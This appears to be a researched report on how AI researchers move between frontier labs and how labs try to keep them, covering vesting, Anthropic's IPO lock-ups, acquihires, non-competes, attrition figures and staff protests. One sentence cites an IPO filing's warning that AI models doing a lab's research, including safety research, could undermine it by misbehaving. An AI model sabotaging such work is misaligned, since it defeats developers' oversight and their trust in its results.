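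This study is the most applicable to labs because they rely on the same kind of teamwork. It also suggests why researchers so often leave in groups, since they keep their shared experience and the old employer loses it. Amodei explained the founding of Anthropic partly in these terms: "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together." Dean and Ghemawat had collaborated for more than two decades, and Dean had recruited Vinyals to Google in 2013. The eight-year horizon is less relevant, because few teams at a frontier lab have existed for eight years or will do the same work for another eight.

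*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German departments that dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, between 1933 and 1940 with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied between departments) in the short run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced it by 0.05, a quarter as much. The bombed departments recovered, while those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

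That four-to-one ratio is weak evidence about AI labs, because they can't train models without chips, whereas a mathematician could work without a building. Waldinger's explanation for the lasting damage is more useful. Losing a star hurt a department especially badly because stars attract other good scientists, so later appointments were weaker too. 刘 and 吕 reported that after the summer of 2026, people in the industry were asking whether Google could still recruit the best researchers. Google can at least raise its offers, which German universities in the 1930s largely couldn't do.

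A star's absence can also help other researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in those fields, but scientists who had never worked with the stars published about 8 percent more, and an unusually large share of the new papers became highly cited. These newcomers drew on different earlier work and seem to have been reluctant to enter the field while the star was alive.

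Something similar could happen inside a lab. A senior researcher influences which proposals get chips, and after that person leaves, managers may fund an approach they had turned down for years. But the biologists who entered these fields could come from anywhere in the world, while a lab can draw only on its employees and the people it can hire. The study also measured the progress of whole fields, which can advance even if the dead scientist's own laboratory closes. Unlike the scientists in the study, Shazeer is still working in his field, so researchers who disagree with him will still have to contend with his work at OpenAI.

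### What the new employer gains

A researcher who moves brings general skill and specific knowledge of how the old lab trains its models. The full set of training choices, which researchers call a recipe, includes the data mixture, the order of training stages, the learning rate at each point, and the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. A complete recipe fills many files, which trade-secret law forbids an employee to take. But an experienced researcher can remember the main choices and the reasons for them, and it is hard for a court to prevent someone from using that knowledge.

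Knowledge of what failed may be worth more, because labs seldom publish it. Suppose a lab has tested 30 ideas at full scale and three have worked. At 20 million yuan per test, towards the low end of Wallstreetcn's range, the 27 failures cost 540 million yuan, or about $75 million. A rival that hires someone who remembers the failures can skip them and start with the three ideas that worked. But the rival may rule out too much, since an idea that failed with one lab's data and model design might work with another's.

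Some information gets out before anybody changes jobs. A job candidate has to show that they did important work, which is difficult to do without describing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Even a careful candidate may reveal which problems their team is working on. Just knowing that an approach works can save a rival months of doubt. OpenAI showed with o1 that training a model to reason at length worked, and although it published few details of its method, DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

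How well a star performs after moving depends on the new employer and on who else moves. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed leading stock analysts who changed investment banks. On average, their performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for analysts who moved alone or to a weaker bank, while those who took teammates with them or moved to a stronger bank showed no significant drop. Shazeer and Jumper both joined labs with at least as much success in language models as Google, so this evidence gives little reason to expect either to do worse. The Discovery Loop founders are working together, but they gave up Google's machines and staff. When they announced the company, it had no other employees and no office.

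The new employer also learns more from some hires than from others. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) traced engineers through their patents and found that they were more likely to pass knowledge to a new company when their expertise was distant from the company's own. By that reasoning, Anthropic has more to learn from Jumper about proteins than OpenAI has from Shazeer about transformers, which its own researchers have studied for years. OpenAI is more likely to benefit from Shazeer's judgment about which experiments to run.

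Xiaomi's models suggest how quickly a newcomer can catch up with the help of such a hire. In March 2026, developers tried an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha, and many guessed that it was DeepSeek's upcoming V4. It came from Luo Fuli's team at Xiaomi. Luo's experience at DeepSeek presumably helped, but DeepSeek also publishes detailed papers on its methods, and Xiaomi could have learned much from those without hiring anyone.

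### One lab's loss and the field's gain

When a researcher takes a method to a rival, the first lab can still use it but loses the advantage it gave. Suppose a researcher takes a method that saves $200 million a year, like the one in the earlier worked example, to three rivals of the same size. The four labs together then save $800 million a year, and the first lab still saves $200 million. But its rivals can now offer models as cheaply as it can, and some of its customers may leave.

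Tacit knowledge is different because the old lab may lose it when the person leaves. If the only engineer who can keep a certain kind of training run stable moves to a rival, the rival gains that ability and the old lab loses it. The field may be worse off for a time, while the old lab repeats mistakes that the engineer would have prevented. Whether a departure helps the field therefore depends partly on how much the person taught others before leaving.

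AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) makes the best-known argument that mobility helps. It compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, and attributes the Valley's greater success partly to engineers who changed jobs often and carried ideas between companies. The book compares only two regions, which differed in many other ways, but the history of frontier labs fits its argument. Amodei said that the group who founded Anthropic strongly believed that models would keep improving with more compute and would also need safety work. Both ideas had developed inside OpenAI, and after the split two companies pursued them with separate budgets.

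A lab that expects people to leave may restrict what each of them knows, so its own teams learn less from each other. If rivals can copy a new method within weeks, a lab that is ahead also has less time to test a model before someone else releases an equivalent. But departures can spread safety methods too. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued the same line of research there.

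The evidence suggests that when a large lab loses a few people, its output falls modestly and temporarily, but the loss of its lead over competitors lasts longer. A small lab, or one that loses a whole team, is much less able to make up for the loss.

### Anthropic's founders

American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to investors. Technology companies routinely warn that they depend on key employees, usually in terms so general that they would fit almost any firm. Anthropic's S-1 filing of October 2026 also lists a more personal risk, Amodei's reputation, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

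A single warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence that the danger is likely. Shareholders can sue over a risk that the company left out, so lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's filing also warns of a newer kind of dependence, on the company's own models, which "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" and could undermine that work by misbehaving.

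The voting rules are more revealing because they specify what happens if particular people leave. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" in which the seven co-founders, through a company they own together, hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

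By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the trust will run Anthropic if enough founders leave. The founders lose their special vote after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). So if one founder left, even Amodei, the other six would still hold 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders would lose control only if at least five of the seven left.

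## What do labs do to keep their people, and does it work?

Anthropic's voting rules keep the founders in control if one of them leaves, but don't stop other employees from leaving. Labs try to keep their staff mainly by giving them shares in instalments. They also make counter-offers, promise people access to chips and freedom in their work, appeal to a shared mission and, where the law allows, restrict where people can work next.

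### Vesting

Vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own promised shares. American technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years. The employee receives a quarter of the shares at the end of the first year and the rest in monthly or quarterly installments after that. An engineer with a $40 million grant gets nothing if they leave after 11 months and keeps $20 million if they leave after two years.

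A rising share price makes employees harder to hire away. If the company's value triples in those two years, the unvested half is worth $60 million, and a rival has to offer roughly that much to make up for the loss. The economist Paul Oyer suggested in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004) that this helps explain why companies give shares to ordinary employees, who can barely affect the share price. A company's shares tend to rise when its industry is booming and rivals are raising their offers, so pay in shares keeps up with those offers without anybody having to renegotiate.

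Rivals can get round vesting by compensating recruits for the equity they would forfeit by leaving. Meta's offers in 2025 included such compensation, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Vesting therefore makes poaching more expensive, but a company as rich as Meta can afford it.

Labs also shorten vesting periods to attract recruits, which makes it easier for the same people to leave. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large grants that in some cases they could turn into cash within months. In December 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI dropped its rule that new employees had to stay six months before any shares vested. Some of Meta's grants, however, may take longer than four years to vest and usually depend on performance, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Some contracts with large signing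 bonuses make people repay part of the money if they leave early, as 宁明亮Seerning notes.

### Tender offers

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so an employee can own $20 million in stock and still lack the cash to buy a house. A tender offer is an arranged sale that lets employees exchange some of their shares for cash. According to 宁明亮Seerning, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in a tender offer in October 2025, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 sold $2.25 billion in total, and the others averaged about $8 million each.

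A tender offer removes one reason to leave, since staff no longer have to join a public company to get cash. But an employee who has just received $30 million can afford to retire or found a start-up. Limiting how much stock each employee can sell reduces that risk, because their remaining wealth still depends on the company.

When Anthropic held a tender offer in April 2026, its employees were reluctant to sell, presumably because they expected the shares to be worth more after a stock-market listing. Younger labs can't count on their employees being as willing to wait. Fortune pointed out that researchers may see options in a company like Thinking Machines as riskier than shares in Google or Anthropic. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff said that the January departures had more to do with money than anything else.

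### Anthropic's stock-market listing

The prospect of a stock market listing gives staff a reason to stay. Employees who leave a private company with stock options often have about 90 days to buy the shares, and may owe tax on them, before they can easily sell. Those who stay until the listing avoid this problem and vest more of their grant. A coming listing also attracts recruits. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) counted it as an advantage that Anthropic and OpenAI had over other labs in June.

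After a company goes public, a lock-up period delays most sales by existing shareholders. They agree with the banks running the offering not to sell, usually for 180 days, as in the model wording published by the law firm Cooley. This is meant to stop many shares being sold at once and pushing down the price.

A lock-up helps keep staff at the company only indirectly, because employees who resign still own their vested shares. Staff who can't sell yet may lack the cash to start a company or take a few years off, and more of their shares vest while they wait. Once they can sell, they no longer need the salary, and many will have received most of their original grant.

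Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They closed that day at $97.17, up from an offer price of $83, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. In August the company had been considering a lock-up longer than 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. It settled on a series of releases, which MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes from the prospectus:

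| Date | Additional shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day | Up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Over the following year | The rest, in stages after each earnings report |

The dated schedule comes from the prospectus, so it is more likely to be right than Rike and Buchanan's account of a single lock-up that frees 3.7 billion shares after 180 days.

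The 315 million shares available on the first day belonged to current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. They were worth about $30.6 billion at that day's closing price. The number of shares released equals only about 11 percent of those underlying employees' options and stock units, so staff still couldn't sell most of their equity. The later releases also include shares held by investors. Staggering the releases prevents thousands of employees from all becoming free to sell on the same day.

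Employees who keep their shares after a listing risk losing money if the price falls. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on their second day of trading. A fall matters little to someone who joined in 2022, but a recent recruit whose grant was based on a higher price may find a rival's offer more attractive.

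Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is the best evidence on what happens after a company goes public. Companies that list differ in many ways from those that don't, so Bernstein compared American companies that completed a listing with others that applied and then withdrew. Stock market swings shortly after the application, which had little to do with the companies themselves, helped determine which companies completed their listings. After listing, companies lost skilled inventors, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. The companies also attracted new inventors and bought technology from outside. Anthropic could do both, though newcomers would not have the shared experience of the teams they replaced.

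### Counter-offers

Labs also bid directly for people who have already resigned. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, seven senior engineers at Meta said the company had offered them extra grants of $400,000 to more than $1 million, vesting over three years, to stay. All the offers above $1 million went to engineers with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. The interviewees knew of no such grants for less senior engineers. One engineer, who was willing to join Google even for lower pay, showed Google Meta's figure, received a higher offer and left.

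Matching an outside offer also encourages other employees to seek offers of their own. If a lab has 100 similar engineers on $1 million a year and matches a $5 million offer to one of them, the extra cost is $4 million a year. If the other 99 then demand and get the same pay, the total rises to $400 million a year. In August 2025, OpenAI pre-emptively gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, according to *The Verge*.

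Amodei has said that Anthropic, by contrast, will let an employee leave rather than raise their pay to match a rival's offer. He argues that individual raises would be unfair to colleagues and damage the company's culture (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026). The policy has been easier to keep because Anthropic's shares were rising so fast that an employee who turned down a large cash offer in 2025 may have gained more from their existing share grant.

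### Compute and freedom

Researchers also care how much compute they can use, because it determines which ideas they can test. Zuckerberg told The Information in 2025 that Meta's recruits wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, giving one researcher 1,000 chips costs about $17.5 million a year. Unlike a bonus, this compute also produces research for the lab. Researchers can't take it with them when they leave, but a rival can promise them more.

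A broken promise can drive people away. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the safety team that Sutskever and Leike ran. When Leike resigned the next year, he complained that the team had struggled to get compute.

Companies can offer researchers freedom, which costs less than chips. *年薪千万不如估值百亿* (万天南, 2026) reports that Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist, received wide authority to hire, and that new researchers could choose their own direction. When Tencent wanted its engineering division to move to a remote office, Yao's group got an exemption. But giving one leader more authority can reduce other people's. In July 2026 Tencent merged its model teams under Yao. ChinaTechNews reported that Pang Tianyu, Tencent's chief research scientist, resigned in November after less than nine months, and that the former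 head of one of the merged departments also began the process of leaving.

Scientists also value permission to publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, compared job offers that the same biologists had received and found that companies that let researchers publish offered lower pay. But publishing gives away a lab's methods and shows rivals whom to recruit. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, and that the stricter rules had frustrated researchers.

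OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. After Vox revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

### Mission

A lab whose employees believe in its purpose can keep some of them for less than rivals would pay. Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview that includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes the question as asking what candidates would do if the stock fell to zero.

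These accounts followed reports that Amodei was worried about the motives of new staff. The reports originated in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 3, 2026), in which one unnamed person said Amodei had expressed concern about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. Axios did not quote Amodei or say how many recruits he had in mind. 新智元 later went further than Axios by putting the remark in quotation marks and presenting it as a warning to staff that more and more people were coming for money.

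Many people online found the complaint funny. According to The Next Web, the engineer Gergely Orosz called it a strange one for a company that reportedly pays more than any other AI lab. But high pay would make the problem worse. When the shares were worth little, few people would have joined Anthropic only to get rich. By 2026, a candidate who cared only about money had good reason to apply and to claim other motives. 新智元 repeats an unconfirmed online story about an applicant who deleted posts in favour of open-source AI, practised arguing that it was a security risk, and got a job paying $1 million a year. An interview about values could plausibly reward this kind of preparation.

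A lab's mission can also make people leave. An employee who joined for safety may leave if the company seems to abandon it, as Leike did at OpenAI, while colleagues who joined for the pay may stay.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, uses both a shared purpose and money to keep staff. 万天南 quotes him, without giving a date or place, as saying that DeepSeek's greatest risk was failing to keep its team stable. Liang said that money and other resources were easy to obtain, and that with a stable team the company would certainly build artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek sets no individual performance targets and discourages overtime. Assigned work takes about half the day, and researchers can explore their own ideas in the other half. Liang also said that a recent round of fundraising had considerably reduced the risk to the team's stability, because it came with generous stock options.

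Reports differ on how serious DeepSeek's losses have been. 万天南 says they affected four core areas of research, but also reports that only ten of the nearly 300 people listed on the V4 paper, about 3 percent, were marked as having left. The list may omit people who left early in the project. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews considers DeepSeek's staff unusually stable. Both accounts can be true if few people left but several of them were important.

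### Acquihires

A company can recruit a whole team of researchers at once through an acquihire, a deal made mainly to obtain another company's staff. In the older form, the buyer purchased the entire start-up. Since 2024, large technology companies have often hired the founders and main researchers instead, and paid to license the start-up's technology. The start-up remains a separate company, and its investors get much of the licence fee.

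This arrangement keeps a team's shared experience intact and is much faster than a normal acquisition. American law requires companies to notify the authorities of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. A non-exclusive licence, which leaves the start-up free to license the same technology to others, generally doesn't count as an acquisition under those rules, and neither does hiring. 宁明亮Seerning counts at least six deals that combined hiring with a licence or a stake, worth more than $40 billion in total. Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with the chip designer Groq accounts for about half.

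Google's deal with Character.AI shows the benefits and the risks. Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. They founded Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters. By 2024 the company had millions of users but needed a lot of money to keep training its own models. That August, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence, and the two founders returned to Google with about 30 colleagues. Most of the staff stayed at Character.AI, which stopped building large models from scratch and began to rely more on other developers' models.

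Shazeer returned to Google but stayed only until June 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for some of its remaining technology licences, according to 宁明亮Seerning. Besides losing its founders, the company had faced lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for harming their children.

Ordinary employees can do badly in such deals because investors are usually paid first. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment, while employees' options were worth almost nothing, according to an analysis that 宁明亮Seerning cites. If engineers expect this outcome, start-ups will find it harder to keep them with options.

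Regulators have examined these deals but have not undone any of the six so far. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could treat the Inflection deal as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how, but it found no serious harm to competition. In January 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a review of deals that combine licensing with hiring. The Justice Department opened an investigation into Nvidia and Groq, and three senators said such deals were effectively mergers. Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department had reached a conclusion by early November.

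### Legal limits on leaving

Most of the leading American labs are in California, where employers generally can't stop staff from joining a competitor. An 1872 state law voids contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has also applied this to non-compete clauses signed elsewhere. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the ban helped Silicon Valley outgrow Boston's Route 128, where employers could enforce such clauses.

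Non-competes make people less likely to change employers. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employers less often than inventors in states that still restricted non-competes. The effect was largest for people with narrow technical specialities, which many researchers at frontier labs have.

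Google DeepMind has more power over its staff in London because English courts will enforce a restriction that protects a legitimate business interest and lasts a reasonable time. An employer can also put someone on garden leave, keeping them away from work on full pay during their notice period. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff faced restrictions of six months to a year. A later Business Insider report, reposted by newscontroller (2026), said that a researcher leaving for Anthropic in June 2026, apparently Jumper, had a year of garden leave.

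Labs release several models a year, so much of what the person knows about unreleased work will be out of date by the time the year ends. That may be worth a year's pay to the old employer. But DeepMind gets no work for that pay, and candidates who know about the restriction may prefer another lab.

In California, labs have to rely mostly on trade-secret law, which protects particular information. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It accused him of copying confidential files after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order had much the same effect as a non-compete, but only for one person accused of taking files.

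The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had recruited several xAI employees to obtain secrets. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had accused its former employees without adequately alleging misconduct by OpenAI. Proving that an engineer copied a file is evidently much easier than proving that the new employer asked for it or used it. Apple has since sued OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

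Chinese employers can use non-competes lasting up to two years if they pay compensation, and some AI staff also face limits on travel. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported the next month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These travel limits make it harder for foreign labs to recruit staff but do little to stop them from moving between Chinese companies. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews.

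### What staff-flow data show

In the People in AI count, Meta lost slightly more research scientists than it hired, and its annual attrition was about 19 percent, the highest of the four frontier labs compared. 宁明亮Seerning reports these figures second-hand. The 19 percent rate and the 785 departures imply a pool of roughly 4,100 research scientists. Some of those who left may have been laid off, since Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025.

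Another data company, Zeki, found a much better ratio for Meta, with three arrivals for every departure in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's figures may differ partly because it includes advanced engineers and covers an earlier period, but the two companies' figures are too far apart for either set to be precise.

Ratios like Zeki's also depend heavily on hiring. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and a ratio of 2 if it hires 200, even though its staff are equally likely to leave in both cases.

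Anthropic's short tenures are misleading for a similar reason. People in AI put the median time that its researchers had spent at the company at 0.8 years, which could suggest that they leave after a few months. But its research staff also grew by about 150 percent in a year, or 2.5-fold. Suppose a lab grows at that pace and nobody ever leaves. The median tenure, *m*, is then the time the lab took to double in size, because half of today's staff joined since it was half as big:

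2.5^*m* = 2, so *m* = ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years.

The table extends the calculation to labs where people do leave, assuming that newcomers and veterans are equally likely to go:

| Growth in a year | Share of staff who leave in a year | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | None | 0.76 years |
| 2.5-fold | 11 percent | 0.67 years |
| 2.5-fold | 20 percent | 0.61 years |
| None | 20 percent | 3.1 years |
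| None | 58 percent | 0.8 years |

Anthropic's growth alone is enough to explain its median tenure of 0.8 years. In a lab that wasn't growing, the same median would mean that more than half the staff left every year.

The claim that nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's researchers joined within the past year is harder to explain. Growth of 150 percent turns 100 researchers into 250, so if nobody left, 150 of the 250, or 60 percent, would be new. For the share to reach 74 percent, about 35 of the original 100 must have left. Zeki's ratio of 22 arrivals to one departure would imply only about seven departures. The 74 percent figure also fits badly with the median tenure. If half the researchers joined in the past 0.8 years and 74 percent in the past year, nearly a quarter joined in the first ten weeks or so of that year. People in AI picks out researchers by keyword, so it may have misclassified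 some people.

A better measure follows people from the day they join, because later hiring doesn't affect it. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated what share of employees were still at each company after two years. If people leave at a steady rate, its results imply the following annual losses:

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied annual attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 percent | 11 percent |
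| Google DeepMind | 78 percent | 12 percent |
| OpenAI | 67 percent | 18 percent |
| Meta | 64 percent | 20 percent |

These figures cover employees of all kinds who were hired by 2023, before the largest pay offers. Even so, their attrition rate for Meta is close to the 19 percent from People in AI. Anthropic kept about as many of its people as DeepMind did, although California law prevents it from using non-competes.

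Anthropic refuses to match offers and keeps more of its staff than Meta, which has made some of the largest offers in the industry. Mission may hold people better than money, but Anthropic's employees also had shares that were rising quickly and that they could not easily sell. These figures don't show whether staff stayed for the mission or were waiting for the listing. That should be easier to tell in 2027, once employees can sell most of their vested shares.

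## How much influence do researchers have over what labs do?

Employees who dislike something their lab is doing can leave, or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people react when an organisation gets worse. He argued that managers take complaints more seriously when the people complaining could leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most go first, and nobody remains to complain. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to demand better service had switched to lorries, and public money made up for the lost fares.

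A threat to leave strengthens an objection only if managers believe it. Suppose 100 researchers sign a letter against a contract that would earn their lab $200 million, and each resignation would cost the lab $10 million. If managers expect ten of them to resign, they expect to lose $100 million and will probably keep the contract. If they expect 40 to resign, the expected loss is $400 million, so dropping the contract is cheaper. Researchers who leave for better pay or to found a company don't put this pressure on a lab, because dropping the contract would not have kept them.

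A researcher who resigns alone may give up millions of dollars in unvested shares and change nothing. A large group that threatens to resign has more influence, because the lab may give in before anyone has to leave. But each member has to believe that the others would leave too, and it helps if another employer is ready to hire them all.

### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business. The non-profit's directors had a first duty to the mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three people from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley).

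On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers resigned that night. The directors gave staff and investors little further explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did.

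Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, November 20, 2023, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless OpenAI's directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, soon publicly promised to match their pay. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

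Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. A law firm reviewed the affair and found in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about AI safety. It also concluded that they had the right to remove him, but that his conduct had not required it.

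The timing suggests that pressure from staff changed the board's decision. Investors had pressed the board all weekend without success, and the directors gave way less than two days after the letter appeared. But the employees' leverage depended on Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its technology. A team that moved there could have continued much of the same work, leaving the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff.

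It is unclear how many people would have left for Microsoft. One employee later told *Business Insider* that nobody had wanted to work there. But the directors would have had to risk the whole company to find out.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, and few investors would have bought shares in a collapsing company. Toner said in a 2024 interview that staff had been led to believe the only possible outcomes were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. The directors had explained little, so employees had few other accounts to rely on.

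OpenAI's leaders had described the board's power to dismiss the chief executive as a safeguard, and Altman said in June 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. When the directors did fire him, employees threatened to leave and forced a reversal within five days. Staff leverage can therefore defeat a formal safeguard as well as act as one. The threat would have worked equally well whether the directors were wrong about Altman, in which case the employees corrected a serious mistake, or right, in which case they disabled the only body that could act on what it knew.

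OpenAI has since rewritten its rules. A non-profit foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Since October 2025, the foundation's safety committee has had explicit authority to halt the release of a model. Employees could still force either body to back down by threatening to quit together, so directors who expect to use these powers have good reason to explain their concerns to staff beforehand.

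### Military contracts

The best-known earlier protest by AI staff was at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel its contract for Project Maven, under which it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned. Google did not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

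Later protests at Google achieved less. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its work for military organisations. Three months later, signatories told *Time* they had received no meaningful response. AI had become more important to Google's business by then, and governments were spending more on it, so the same concession would have cost the company more.

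In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the US government had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and after criticism from staff and the public, it added wording to the deal that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance.

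The signatories wanted the labs to present a common front, but they got only a clause in OpenAI's contract. Customers were also complaining, so OpenAI might have made the change without pressure from employees.

Anthropic's staff and executives were mostly on the same side in the dispute over the designation, and a court did more than either group to end it. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on August 27, 2026, that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Staff pressure mattered more when Anthropic tried to settle with the Pentagon. Curi reported that researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal.

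That may have helped Anthropic as well as hindering it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. An executive who can truthfully tell officials that the best researchers would quit over a clause has a better chance of getting it removed. But if the officials refuse, the company may lose the deal.

### Political spending and state laws

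Some OpenAI employees criticised Leading the Future, the political group that Brockman dropped a planned donation to. They also wanted OpenAI to stop opposing AI regulation and the candidates who supported it. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would require more transparency from AI companies and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring about this change in position.

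An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. People close to the AI companies said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make the rules as favourable as possible.

A company that expects a bill to pass has reason to support it late, whatever its staff think. Cancelling a donation also costs nothing directly, and Brockman's decision did not recover the money he had already given. The clearest evidence of staff influence would be a decision that cost OpenAI a lot of money or went against the political mood, but cancelling the donation and supporting the bills did neither.

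Some outsiders nevertheless believe that researchers have real power. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is better evidence than employees' own accounts, because people usually have more reason to exaggerate their own influence than their opponents'. But critics of a company's policy may also find it convenient to blame its staff.

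### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

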